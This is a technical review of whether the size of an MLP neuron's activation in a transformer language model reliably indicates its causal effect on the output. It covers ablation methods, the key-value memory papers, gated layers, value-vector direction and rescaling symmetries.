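# Neuron Activation as a Proxy for Causal Influence in Language Model MLP Layers

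## MLP neurons, their activations and what causal influence means

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all such models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately and is also called a feed-forward layer or FFN. An MLP layer contains thousands of small units called neurons. Each neuron has an activation, a single number, at every token position. Researchers who want to know which neurons mattered for an output often rank them by activation, study those at the top, and treat those near zero as having done nothing.

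The activation proxy uses the size of a neuron's activation to estimate the size of its causal effect on the output. It relies on the description of MLP layers in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). It is also practical because activations take almost no extra compute to obtain. Whether the proxy is accurate depends on what happens between the activation and the output.

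### The residual stream and the sum over neurons

At each token position the model carries a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, a vector that represents the token. Each block computes a new vector from the stream and adds it back in, so that one layer amounts to

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it. Whatever a block adds stays in the sum unless a later block adds something that cancels it. After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream (divides the vector by a measure of its size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit. The softmax function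 then turns the logits into probabilities.

Now take one MLP layer and write h for the normalized stream that enters it. In the original design the layer has two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function f between them. Each neuron i owns one row of the input matrix, its key vector k_i, and one column of the output matrix, its value vector v_i. Its activation is m_i = f(k_i · h), and the output of the layer, bias terms aside, is

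MLP(h) = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + … + m_n v_n

This is the ordinary matrix formula written out term by term, and it is exact. Each term m_i v_i is a sub-update, the vector that one neuron adds to the stream on one input. Training fixes v_i, so only m_i varies with the input. Doubling the activation doubles the length of the vector the neuron adds, and a neuron with zero activation adds nothing. Most of the intuition behind the activation proxy comes from this scaling.

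A layer has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, typically four times as many according to Elhage and colleagues. The model Geva and colleagues studied has 4,096 neurons per layer and a stream of 1,024 dimensions. That many value vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another, so the sub-updates of different neurons overlap and can reinforce or cancel each other.

### Activation functions, and which number is the activation

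Three choices of f are common. ReLU, the oldest, is max(0, z). GELU is zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. SiLU, also known as Swish, is z/(1 + e^(−z)). For large positive inputs all three come close to z itself, and they differ mostly on the negative side:

| Input z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
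| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

With ReLU, an inactive neuron has an activation of exactly zero, so its sub-update is also zero. GELU can output negative as well as positive values, as *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) notes, and so can SiLU. In a model with either function, almost every neuron has a nonzero activation on almost every input, so calling a neuron "weakly active" requires choosing a threshold.

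Most recent open models use a gated MLP, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested in several versions:

MLP(h) = W_down(σ(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

Here σ is one of the functions above and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A gated neuron therefore has two input vectors, one for the gate, which passes through σ, and one for the up-projection, which stays linear. The neuron multiplies the two results, and its column of W_down is its value vector. Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to offset the extra matrix's parameters and still got better predictions, which he could not explain. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the SiLU version, called SwiGLU, has since become a standard part of open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. Google's Gemma models use GELU in the gate.

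The activation m of a gated neuron is the product of the gate and the up-projection, because this product multiplies the value vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain how this affects the sign of m in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. When the gate is strongly positive, the sign of the up-projection decides whether the neuron adds or subtracts its value vector, so a strong activation can be a large negative number. When the input to the gate is slightly below zero, SiLU returns a small negative value, and m takes the opposite sign to the up-projection. The sign is also partly a convention, because reversing the signs of both the up-projection weights and the value vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. Any sensible form of the activation proxy must therefore use the absolute value of m.

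Papers use "neuron" and "activation" differently, so readers should check the definitions before comparing results. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) writes the gated formula as above but takes only the gate, σ(W_gate h), as the neuron's activation. The two conventions can order neurons in opposite ways. Suppose neuron A has a gate input of 3 and an up-projection of 0.01, while neuron B has a gate input of 0.5 and an up-projection of −6. With SiLU, the gates are 2.86 for A and 0.31 for B. The products are 0.03 and −1.87, so A's sub-update is tiny and B's activation is about 65 times as large in magnitude. In work on circuits (small sets of components that account for a behaviour), "neuron" has sometimes meant a coordinate of the MLP output, after W_down has mixed all the neurons together. *Language Model Circuits Are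 Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues for using the values before W_down, which are the activations as defined above.

### Causal influence as the result of an intervention

An activation is something a researcher observes. Causal influence concerns what the output would have been had the activation been different, and in a neural network it is possible to find out by running the model again with that one number changed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, make the connection with the formal theory of causation explicit: the graph of the model's computations serves as the causal graph, and an intervention, in the notation do(m_i = c), replaces the rule that normally sets m_i with the constant c. If Y is some measure of the output, the effect of the intervention on input x is

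effect = Y(x with do(m_i = c)) − Y(x)

The definition leaves the experimenter to choose Y, c and how much of the model to recompute.

The first choice in measuring influence is which output to measure, and a neuron can count as influential on one measure and irrelevant on another. McGrath and colleagues use the logit of the model's most likely token minus the average logit, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Arora and colleagues use the difference between two logits, such as that of "are" minus that of "is" after "The parents". Other experimenters measure the probability of the correct answer. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, use the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A coarser measure than any of these is how often the top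 token is still correct, since a neuron may shift the probabilities considerably without changing the top token.

Averaging effects over inputs can mislead in a similar way. If a neuron raises a logit on half the inputs and lowers it equally on the other half, its average effect is zero. Stolfo and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute value of the change on each input before averaging.

Next comes the replacement value. To ablate a neuron is to knock out its normal activation, but *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so an ablation has to write in something else. Three substitutes are in common use:

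- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which removes the sub-update entirely.
- Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a dataset. For *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) this meant an average over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value the neuron has on some other input. McGrath and colleagues, who did this with whole layers, drew replacements from 15 other prompts and found the results noisy from one replacement to the next. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) the other input is random characters, random tokens or text that a language model generated.

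In each case, the immediate change to the residual stream is (c − m_i) v_i. For a given value vector, the length of this change depends only on the activation if c = 0; otherwise it also depends on c. The choice of ablation can therefore change which neurons look important.

### Direct and total effect

Changing the stream by (c − m_i) v_i can affect the logits directly through the unembedding matrix, and can also alter what later attention blocks and MLP layers compute. It also alters the divisor in the final normalization, which depends on the stream vector's length.

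The direct effect counts only the straight route. To compute it, one holds the later layers and the normalization scale at their original values. Everything left is linear, so the direct effect on the logit of token t has a closed form:

direct effect = (c − m_i) × (v_i · u_t) / s

where u_t is the vector for token t in the unembedding matrix (including the learned weights of the normalization) and s is the original scale. If m_i = 0.5, v_i · u_t = 4 and s = 10, zero ablation lowers the logit by 0.2. Activation is one factor in this product, and the proxy ignores the others.

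The total effect is the whole change in output when one alters the neuron and recomputes everything after it. It shows what the model would do without the neuron's normal contribution, which is the practical question, but it has no formula comparable to the direct effect's. The difference between the two effects is easy to isolate for neurons in the last MLP layer, because no later layers follow and only the normalization scale can change in response. Stolfo and colleagues use this by mean-ablating a last-layer neuron and measuring the change in loss, once with the scale free to change (total effect) and once with it held fixed (direct effect).

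Older work defines "direct effect" and "indirect effect" differently from the ablation literature. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), the intervention changes the input text, and the neuron may carry some of that change's effect to the output. The direct effect is the part of the text's influence that bypasses the neuron, and the indirect effect is the part that passes through it. Readers who apply these definitions to ablation papers will read some results backwards.

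### Three versions of the activation proxy

People who use activation as a guide to influence rely on different claims, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

The ranking claim is that, on a given input, a neuron with a larger activation matters more than a neuron with a smaller one. Anyone who explains a prediction by listing the twenty most active neurons is assuming this.

The more modest single-neuron claim is that if a neuron's activation is close to zero, ablating that neuron alone hardly changes the output. This can be true even if activation puts the strongly active neurons in quite the wrong order. Researchers who discard every neuron below an activation threshold before looking more closely need at least this claim to be true. Arora and colleagues note that Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used such a threshold in their circuit-tracing work to select neurons for comparison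 with learned features.

The joint claim is that one can ablate all the weakly active neurons together and still get nearly the same output. Sparse activation methods, which skip some neurons on each input to save computation, depend on this claim. It does not follow from the single-neuron claim, because one can't tell from the size of a single activation whether many small effects will cancel or add up. For example, 10,000 weakly active neurons might each have a direct effect of size 0.001 on a token's logit. If the signs are random, the sum is around 0.1, which hardly matters. If all the effects are positive, the sum is 10, which multiplies the token's odds by about 22,000.

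### What the proxy saves

A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. The model must compute all the activations to make its prediction, so a researcher only has to store them. Ablation takes far more compute because it requires a separate forward pass for each neuron.

Qwen3 4B, an open model from Alibaba that is small by current standards, has 36 layers with 9,728 neurons each, or 350,208 in total. It is the largest model in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), by Li and Subramani. Ablating its neurons one by one takes 350,208 forward passes for a single prompt and 350 million for a thousand prompts. Ablating a neuron doesn't change the output of the layers below it, so reusing that output saves roughly half the computation on average. The pass counts assume that each ablation covers all token positions at once. Testing every position separately multiplies them by the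 length of the prompt.

This problem mostly disappears for larger parts of the model. Qwen3 4B has 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, and running one pass for each is manageable for a single prompt. Earlier researchers had tested every neuron of smaller models one at a time, but *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) judged this impractical for models with billions of parameters and intervened on the outputs of whole blocks in its main experiments.

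The joint claim cannot be tested exhaustively, even in small models. Qwen3 4B has about 61 billion pairs of neurons and far more sets of three. An experimenter therefore has to decide in advance which sets to ablate, and choosing one by an activation cutoff takes the least compute.

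## Where the assumption comes from: feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Researchers who rank neurons by activation often cite "Geva et al.", which can mean either of two papers. The first, on key-value memories, came out in December 2020, but most later work dates it 2021, when it appeared at a conference. It is mostly about what makes a neuron activate and what its value vector encodes. The second, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), splits the output of an MLP layer into the contributions of single neurons. This is closer to the activation proxy, though the paper does not rank neurons by activation alone.

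### Keys, values and memory coefficients

A key-value memory stores pairs of vectors. To look something up, one compares a query with every key and reads out a mixture of the values, in which the values with the best-matching keys get the most weight. In the neural version that Geva and colleagues took from earlier work by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, a softmax sets the weights:

memory(x) = p_1 v_1 + p_2 v_2 + … + p_n v_n, with p_i proportional to exp(x · k_i)

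An MLP layer computes the same kind of sum, but with a function such as ReLU instead of the softmax. The paper calls a neuron's activation, m_i, its memory coefficient.

Softmax weights are positive and add up to 1, so a weight of 0.2 is a fifth of the total. Feed-forward layers have no softmax, and their activations can add up to any number, so one can't tell from an activation of 0.2 alone whether the neuron supplied much or little of the layer's output.

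### What the 2020 experiments measured

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters and ReLU activations, called WikiLM in the 2022 paper. Its developers had trained it on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons per layer, or 160 of the model's 65,536. They computed each sampled neuron's activation on every prefix (the beginning of a sentence up to some word) in the training data and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations. Graduate students then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared.

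They found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6, and 65% to 80% of the prefixes matched at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly shallow, such as prefixes ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, more of the patterns concerned meaning. For example, one neuron in the top layer activated most strongly on text about television shows.

This procedure compares a single neuron's activations across inputs. The neuron's value vector is the same on every input, so the neuron adds the longest vector to the residual stream on the prefix where its activation is highest. The activation proxy compares different neurons on a single input, and their value vectors differ. The pattern experiment gives no evidence about that comparison, even though both methods select the highest activations.

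The researchers read each value vector by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix and applying a softmax. They then checked whether the most probable token was the one that actually followed the neuron's top prefix. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the agreement rose, reaching 3.5%. Random guessing would produce 0.0004%, so the agreement is far above chance, but the great majority of neurons do not match even in the upper layers. The researchers also took the 100 value vectors with the most confident predictions, nearly all of them from layers 11 to 16, and compared each with 50 prefixes instead of one. For 46 of the 100, at least one prefix matched. They suggested that value vectors in the lower layers may not use the same coordinates as the final output, so the unembedding matrix cannot decode them.

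The last set of measurements concerned whole layers. On 4,000 prefixes from the validation set, between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons had a nonzero activation, or roughly 400 to 2,000 neurons. In every layer, the full output's top token matched none of the value vectors' top tokens in at least 68% of the examples. When one did match, the example was often easy: the target was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of these cases, and the prefix was shorter than five tokens in 43%. The authors concluded that a layer's prediction is usually a composition of many neurons. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with explaining a prediction by its few most active neurons, although people cite the paper to support that practice.

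### Sub-updates and token scores

Geva and colleagues introduced the term sub-update in 2022 for the product m_i v_i, and worked out what one such product does to the probability of a token. Take the residual stream x at some layer and add a single sub-update to it. Let e_w be the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token w. If one decodes the stream at this point as though it were the final output, and leaves out the normalization step, the probability of w is

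p(w | x + m_i v_i) = exp(e_w · x + e_w · m_i v_i) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same expression over all tokens. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so

p(w | x + m_i v_i) ∝ exp(e_w · x) × exp(m_i (e_w · v_i))

The first factor comes from what the stream already contained, and the second comes from what the neuron adds. The exponent in the second factor, m_i (e_w · v_i), is the neuron's score for token w. The static part of the score, e_w · v_i, is fixed after training and ranks the whole vocabulary for that neuron. The dynamic part is the activation m_i, which depends on the input but is the same for every token in the vocabulary.

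For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.5 and static scores of 4 for "coffee" and −1 for "percent". Its token scores are then 2 and −0.5, so it multiplies the weight of "coffee" by about 7.4 and that of "percent" by about 0.6, before the division by Z. The paper treats a positive score as raising a token's probability and a negative score as lowering it, which ignores the change in Z.

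According to the paper, the coefficients "allow comparing the contribution of value vectors in a specific update". Taken alone, this remark amounts to the activation proxy. But to find the most important neurons in a layer, the paper ranks them by the length of the sub-update, |m_i| · ‖v_i‖, where ‖v_i‖ is the length of the value vector. It uses the absolute value of m_i because GPT-2, the second model it studies, uses GELU, and neurons with negative activations sometimes reached the top ten.

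The case for studying single neurons came from an annotation task. Graduate students looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens of value vectors drawn at random from each layer and marked those that shared a concept. The top tokens of one GPT-2 vector included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". About 55% of the tokens in WikiLM and 37% in GPT-2 belonged to a concept, compared with 23% and 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. For the outputs of whole layers, the shares were 20% and 12% after groups of stopwords and punctuation were excluded. Single neurons are therefore easier to interpret than the sums they form, but a neuron's interpretability doesn't show how much it affects the output.

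### The ten longest sub-updates against ten random ones

The result that best supports the proxy comes from Geva and colleagues, who ran WikiLM and a 24-layer GPT-2 on 2,000 examples from the WikiText-103 validation set. Both models have 4,096 neurons per layer. The researchers looked for saturation events, in which an MLP layer lifts the model's eventual prediction to first place, where it stays until the end, and elimination events, in which an MLP layer pushes the leading candidate down the ranking. For each event, they computed the scores that the promoted or demoted token received from the layer's ten longest sub-updates, which they call dominant, and from ten random ones. The table gives the highest, mean and lowest score in each set of ten, averaged over the events.

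| Model and event | Sub-updates | Maximum | Mean | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, saturation | dominant | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, saturation | random | 0.2 | 0.01 | −0.2 |
| GPT-2, elimination | dominant | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| GPT-2, elimination | random | 0.1 | below 0.01 | −0.1 |
| WikiLM, saturation | dominant | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM, saturation | random | 0.02 | below 0.01 | −0.02 |
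| WikiLM, elimination | dominant | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |
| WikiLM, elimination | random | 0.02 | below 0.01 | −0.02 |

The authors mainly wanted to know how layers build a prediction. Tokens that reached first place had been strongly promoted by a few neurons, while tokens that lost it had mean scores near zero, so they argued that layers work by promoting new candidates and seldom suppress old ones directly. They also concluded from the gap between dominant and random sub-updates that "higher coefficients translate to greater influence on the output distribution", which is the closest either paper comes to stating the activation proxy.

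The experiment supports the claim less than its wording suggests. The dominant neurons were those with the longest sub-updates, and this length depends on both the activation and the value vector, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Selecting neurons this way also partly determines the outcome. A token's score is the dot product of e_w with the sub-update, and its size cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the longest sub-updates will tend to produce the largest scores. The dominant neurons also had opposing effects. In GPT-2's saturation events, one of the ten raised the winning token's score by 8.5 on average while another lowered it by 4.9. In WikiLM, the opposing scores nearly cancelled, and the mean was below 0.01, as it was for the random neurons.

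Some of the largest scores may not have changed the prediction. They came from small groups of value vectors, 1.7% of the total in GPT-2 and 1.1% in WikiLM. One group, in the upper layers, promotes rare tokens that the model is unlikely to produce. The paper suggests that these vectors pass the existing distribution along without changing its top tokens. If so, a neuron can add one of the longest vectors in its layer without changing the predicted token.

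An appendix explains why the authors looked at only ten neurons. It defines the contribution of a sub-update as its share of the summed lengths in the layer:

contribution of neuron i = |m_i| ‖v_i‖ / (|m_1| ‖v_1‖ + … + |m_n| ‖v_n‖)

Ten neurons are 0.24% of a layer, but together they typically accounted for about 5% of the sum, and for more than 10% in some layers, such as layers 8 to 16 of WikiLM and the first layer of GPT-2. A dominant neuron therefore typically adds a vector roughly twenty times as long as the average one. The other 4,086 neurons, which the authors left out, account for the remaining 95%, and their combined effect depends on how much their vectors cancel.

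The ten dominant neurons were informative. Similar value vectors were grouped into clusters, and the clusters that the top ten belonged to at each layer of WikiLM were used to guess whether the model had already settled on its prediction. Stopping at that point saved 20% of the computation and gave the model's own final prediction 94.1% of the time, about as good as classifiers trained on the full residual stream. This shows that the neurons reflect the state of the prediction, but they could do so without causing it.

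### Setting ten activations to 3

Only one experiment in the two papers changed any activations. To make GPT-2 less toxic, Geva and colleagues hand-picked ten value vectors whose top tokens were words such as "safe" and "thank". They set the activation of each to 3, which they describe as relatively high. The model then wrote 20-token continuations of 1,225 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text. The share of continuations classed as toxic by the Perspective API, an automatic scorer, fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3.

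A repeat of the test used ten vectors drawn at random from those whose top tokens the Perspective API had rated as harmless, again with activations set to 3. Toxic continuations fell only to 52.7%. The two sets of neurons had identical activations, but the first lowered the toxicity rate almost five times as much as the second. The experiment shows that high activations can change what a model writes, but the size of the change depends on which neurons are active.

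It does not test the other half of the proxy, that neurons with low activation have little influence. Neither paper ablated such a neuron to see whether the output stayed the same. Raising a neuron's activation to 3 shows the effect of an activation of 3, but not whether the small value it replaced had any effect. The token scores in the ten-against-ten comparison do not show this either, because they leave out the effects of later layers. The authors listed the interplay between MLP layers and attention heads among the limitations, and allowed that combinations of value vectors might have meanings that single vectors lack.

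### How later papers use the two results

The models in these experiments are small and old, and their MLP layers have no gates. Researchers have since applied the key-value description to much larger gated models, and some state it more firmly than the original measurements allow. Tyagi, Cen and colleagues (2026) write in *DART-ing Through the Drift* that an MLP layer "is regarded as a knowledge lookup table", citing the key-value paper. They add, citing Meng and colleagues, that for text from one domain of knowledge, only that domain's neurons will have higher activation values. A lookup table returns single entries, but in WikiLM the layer's top token usually matched none of its entries.

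On this basis, Tyagi and colleagues skip neurons while a model generates text. They square each neuron's activation, sum the squares over a window of tokens, keep the neurons with the highest totals in each layer and set the rest to zero. The score does not include the length of the value vector. They drop up to 70% of the MLP neurons in their tests. They also report that choosing neurons from the prompt alone can fail, because a neuron that was inactive while the model read the prompt can become critical when the text later changes subject. In one of their examples, the model with a fixed selection became incoherent at such a change, while the full model did not. Their method therefore monitors the attention outputs and chooses neurons again when those outputs shift.

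*How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) compares the number of active neurons in Llama 3.1 70B with and without prompts that elicit step-by-step reasoning. The paper counts a neuron as activated if the output of its activation function is above zero, and states that this definition "aligns with prior work by Geva et al." The rule separates neurons that add something from neurons that add nothing in a model that uses ReLU, such as WikiLM, but not in a gated model.

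The same rule comes not only from the key-value papers but also from research into sparse computation, where zeros can be omitted from a matrix multiplication without changing the result. Mu, Feng and colleagues (2024) draw on this research in *Revealing the Parallel Multilingual Learning within Large Language Models*. They extend the count to GELU and SiLU, arguing that both functions shrink negative inputs to nearly zero. For gated layers, they treat the up-projection and the value vector as a single unit and look only at the gate. By this count, about 27% of the neurons in Qwen-14B are active. But a neuron with a gate input of −1 and an up-projection of −6 counts as inhibited, even though its activation is 1.6 (SiLU turns −1 into −0.27, which is multiplied by −6).

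*Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) also starts from the key-value description. It represents each neuron by its mean absolute activation on each text sample, standardized using the neuron's mean and standard deviation across all samples. This score measures how unusual the activation is for that neuron, but not how much the neuron adds to the residual stream, and it again omits the value vector.

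Several recent papers do include the value vector. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) scores neurons by |m| · ‖v‖ and presents this as following from the key-value view. It ranks neurons across all layers at once, whereas Geva and colleagues ranked them within a layer. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) uses the same product on the grounds that activation reflects how strongly a neuron responds to an input, but not how much it influences the representation that follows. *NEAT* (2025) lists |m|, ‖v‖ and their product as three separate baselines for choosing neurons. The 2022 paper used the product, so a researcher who cites that paper for ranking by |m| alone has dropped one of the two factors.

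Researchers can accept the key-value description without selecting neurons by activation. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, cite both papers by Geva and colleagues for the weighted sum of value vectors. But to find the neurons that Llama 3 models use for arithmetic, they estimate each neuron's effect from gradients, then check the top candidates by replacing their activations and measuring the change in output. Afterwards, they compare each chosen neuron's activation across inputs, as in the 2020 pattern experiment, to find which sums make it most active.

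### Key-value neurons and sparse autoencoders

By 2025 much of the research on what models represent had moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few feature vectors from a large learned set. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these learned features are better than the ones an MLP layer already has. It treats each neuron's value vector as a feature and the neuron's activation as the strength of that feature, then evaluates both the MLP features and the learned ones on SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. The five models tested include Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have gated MLP layers.

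Neurons and autoencoder features scored in similar ranges. In one test, a language model summarizes when a feature is active and then predicts its activity on new text. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, neurons scored 0.71 and autoencoder features 0.78. Neurons in a randomly initialized model scored 0.68, so part of this success does not come from training. One author also inspected 50 features of each kind without knowing their origin, and found a clear pattern in 14 of the neurons and 15 of the autoencoder features. The author still recognized the neurons 86% of the time, because their activations tended to be small and highly variable.

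The benchmark also has an intervention test, which measures how often editing features changes one fact about an entity, such as the continent a country belongs to. On Gemma-2-2B, the score was only about 0.01 for neurons and 0.002 for autoencoder features. A feature can thus have a recognizable activation pattern without giving a researcher much control over the output.

In the variant closest to the activation proxy, Ye and colleagues kept only the ten largest activations in a layer and set the rest to zero. Those ten neurons explained 16% of the variance in the layer's output in Gemma-2-2B, where a layer has 9,216 neurons, and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B. These figures aren't on the same scale as the 5% from 2022, which adds up plain lengths, because variance depends on squared lengths and on how the vectors combine. Choosing the ten by activation times the length of the value vector gave the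 same percentages. The paper doesn't mention taking absolute values, so the selection may have excluded neurons with large negative activations, which are common in gated layers. Selecting by absolute value might explain somewhat more of the variance.

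## What activation leaves out: the length and direction of the value vector

Neither a neuron's activation nor the length of its sub-update, which Geva and colleagues used to rank neurons, depends on the direction of the value vector. We can see how much direction matters by calculating how the output changes when a single activation is set to zero.

### The effect of removing one sub-update

Let r be the residual stream at one token position, just after the MLP layer has added its output. Let F be the chosen measure of the output, such as the logit of one token, written as a function of r. To find F(r), one runs the rest of the model from this point. Zero ablation replaces r with r − m·v, so

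effect = F(r − m v) − F(r)

This is the total effect, and it is exact but expensive to compute. There is a cheaper approximation. Very close to r, the function F is almost a sloping plane. Its gradient g is a vector that points in the direction in which F rises fastest, and the length of g is the steepness in that direction. For a small step, the change in F is the dot product of the gradient and the step:

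effect ≈ −m (g · v) = −m × ‖v‖ × ‖g‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between v and g. The steepness ‖g‖ depends on the input and on the choice of F, but all neurons in a layer share it at a given position, because they all write to the same point in the stream. The cosine depends on the neuron, the input and F together. Within a layer, then, the order of the neurons depends on m, ‖v‖ and cos θ, and the activation proxy uses only the first. Between layers ‖g‖ differs as well.

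The formula for the direct effect is a special case. If one freezes the later layers and the final normalization scale, the gradient for the logit of token t is u_t / s, and the estimate is exact because the remaining computation is linear. If the later layers can respond, g includes only the part of their response that is proportional to the step. The largest omitted term is ½ m² (v · Hv), where the matrix H describes how the gradient changes around r. Halving the activation halves the first-order estimate but cuts this error to a quarter. The estimate is therefore most accurate for short sub-updates, including those from most neurons with weak activations.

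For a step of any length there is also an upper limit. Let L be the greatest steepness of F anywhere on the straight line between r and r − m·v. Since F cannot change faster than L per unit of distance, and the distance is |m| · ‖v‖,

|effect| ≤ L × |m| × ‖v‖

### What a small or a large activation guarantees

This limit is the best argument for ignoring weakly active neurons. As m approaches zero with everything else fixed, the effect of zero ablation must approach zero too. But how small m has to be depends on L and ‖v‖. To be sure that zeroing a neuron changes a logit by less than 0.01 when L is 5 and ‖v‖ is 2, a researcher needs m to be below 0.001. If ‖v‖ is 0.5, the cutoff is 0.004, and if L is 50, both cutoffs are ten times lower. A single activation threshold for all neurons is therefore safe only if no value vector is unusually long and the output is nowhere unusually sensitive,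 and researchers can't check either condition by looking at activations.

A large activation does not guarantee any first-order effect, because the effect is zero whenever v is at a right angle to g, however large m is. Near-right angles are common in spaces with many dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size, which is 0.03 for a stream of 1,024 dimensions and 0.016 for one of 4,096. Trained value vectors are not random, but a neuron whose function is unrelated to the token in question could easily have a value vector whose cosine with g is that small. Its effect would then be about 2% of the maximum for a sub-update of that length.

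Consider two neurons in the same layer, at a position where ‖g‖ = 1:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation, m | 4 | 0.3 |
| Length of value vector, ‖v‖ | 0.5 | 2 |
| Length of sub-update, m·‖v‖ | 2 | 0.6 |
| Cosine between v and g | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Size of first-order effect | 0.04 | 0.3 |

Neuron A has 13 times the activation of neuron B and adds a vector more than three times as long, yet removing B changes the output 7.5 times as much. If F is a token's logit, zeroing A divides the token's odds by 1.04 and zeroing B divides them by 1.35. B's cosine of 0.5 is high for a space with thousands of dimensions, but B would still have the larger effect with a cosine of 0.1. A researcher who lists the most active neurons would put A first, and one who discards activations below 0.5 would miss B. Ranking by the length of the sub-update instead narrows the gap but still puts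 A first.

### Activations have no common unit

The comparison of 4 with 0.3 has a more basic problem, which is that a neuron's activation can change without any change in what the model computes. Take a ReLU neuron with key vector k, bias b and value vector v. Multiply k and b by some positive number c, and divide v by c. Because max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z), the activation becomes c times as large:

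new activation = ReLU(c (k · h) + c b) = c m

new sub-update = (c m)(v / c) = m v

The sub-update is unchanged, so every later layer receives the same input and the model gives the same output for every text. If A is a ReLU neuron, setting c to 1/20 reduces its activation from 4 to 0.2 and lengthens its value vector from 0.5 to 10. A now ranks below B by activation, although the model computes the same function. Each neuron can have its own c, so the active neurons on any single input can be ranked in any order.

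Gated layers have the same freedom in the up-projection. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) states that one can rescale each neuron's up-projection by any nonzero factor and undo it exactly in the down-projection, leaving the gate unchanged. A negative factor flips the activation's sign, so the sign convention that Gerstner and Schütze describe is one case of this rule. Rescaling the gate does change the model, as *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out, because SiLU's output is not proportional to its input. SiLU(1) is 0.73, while SiLU(2) is 1.76, more than twice as large. Papers that define activation as the gate alone therefore at least use a number with a fixed scale.

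In ungated models with GELU, such as GPT-2, the symmetry is not exact either. GELU(2) is 1.95, while twice GELU(1) is 1.68. Activations in these models therefore have a definite scale, but a neuron with a long value vector still adds more to the residual stream per unit of activation than a neuron with a short one.

Only measurement can show how far the neurons in a real model are from sharing a common scale. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Multiplying a gated neuron's up-projection row a by c and dividing its value vector v by c makes the penalty on them proportional to c²‖a‖² + ‖v‖²/c², which is lowest when the two rescaled vectors have equal length. Weight decay therefore pushes each neuron towards one particular c, but neurons can still differ in scale, since one may end up with two vectors of length 0.5 and another with two of length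 2.

The best evidence on released models concerns attention. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) examined eight public checkpoints, all text encoders or vision models, in which a similar rescaling symmetry links pairs of attention matrices. Rescaling by factors between 0.837 and 1.077 was enough to balance the pairs, so training had left them close to balance. But engineers also rescale models on purpose. Kim notes that some quantization methods, which store weights and activations at lower precision, even out the weight ranges of neighbouring layers or move scale from activations into weights. These steps are meant to preserve the model's function, but ranking neurons by activation before and after such a step could give two different lists for what is in effect the same model.

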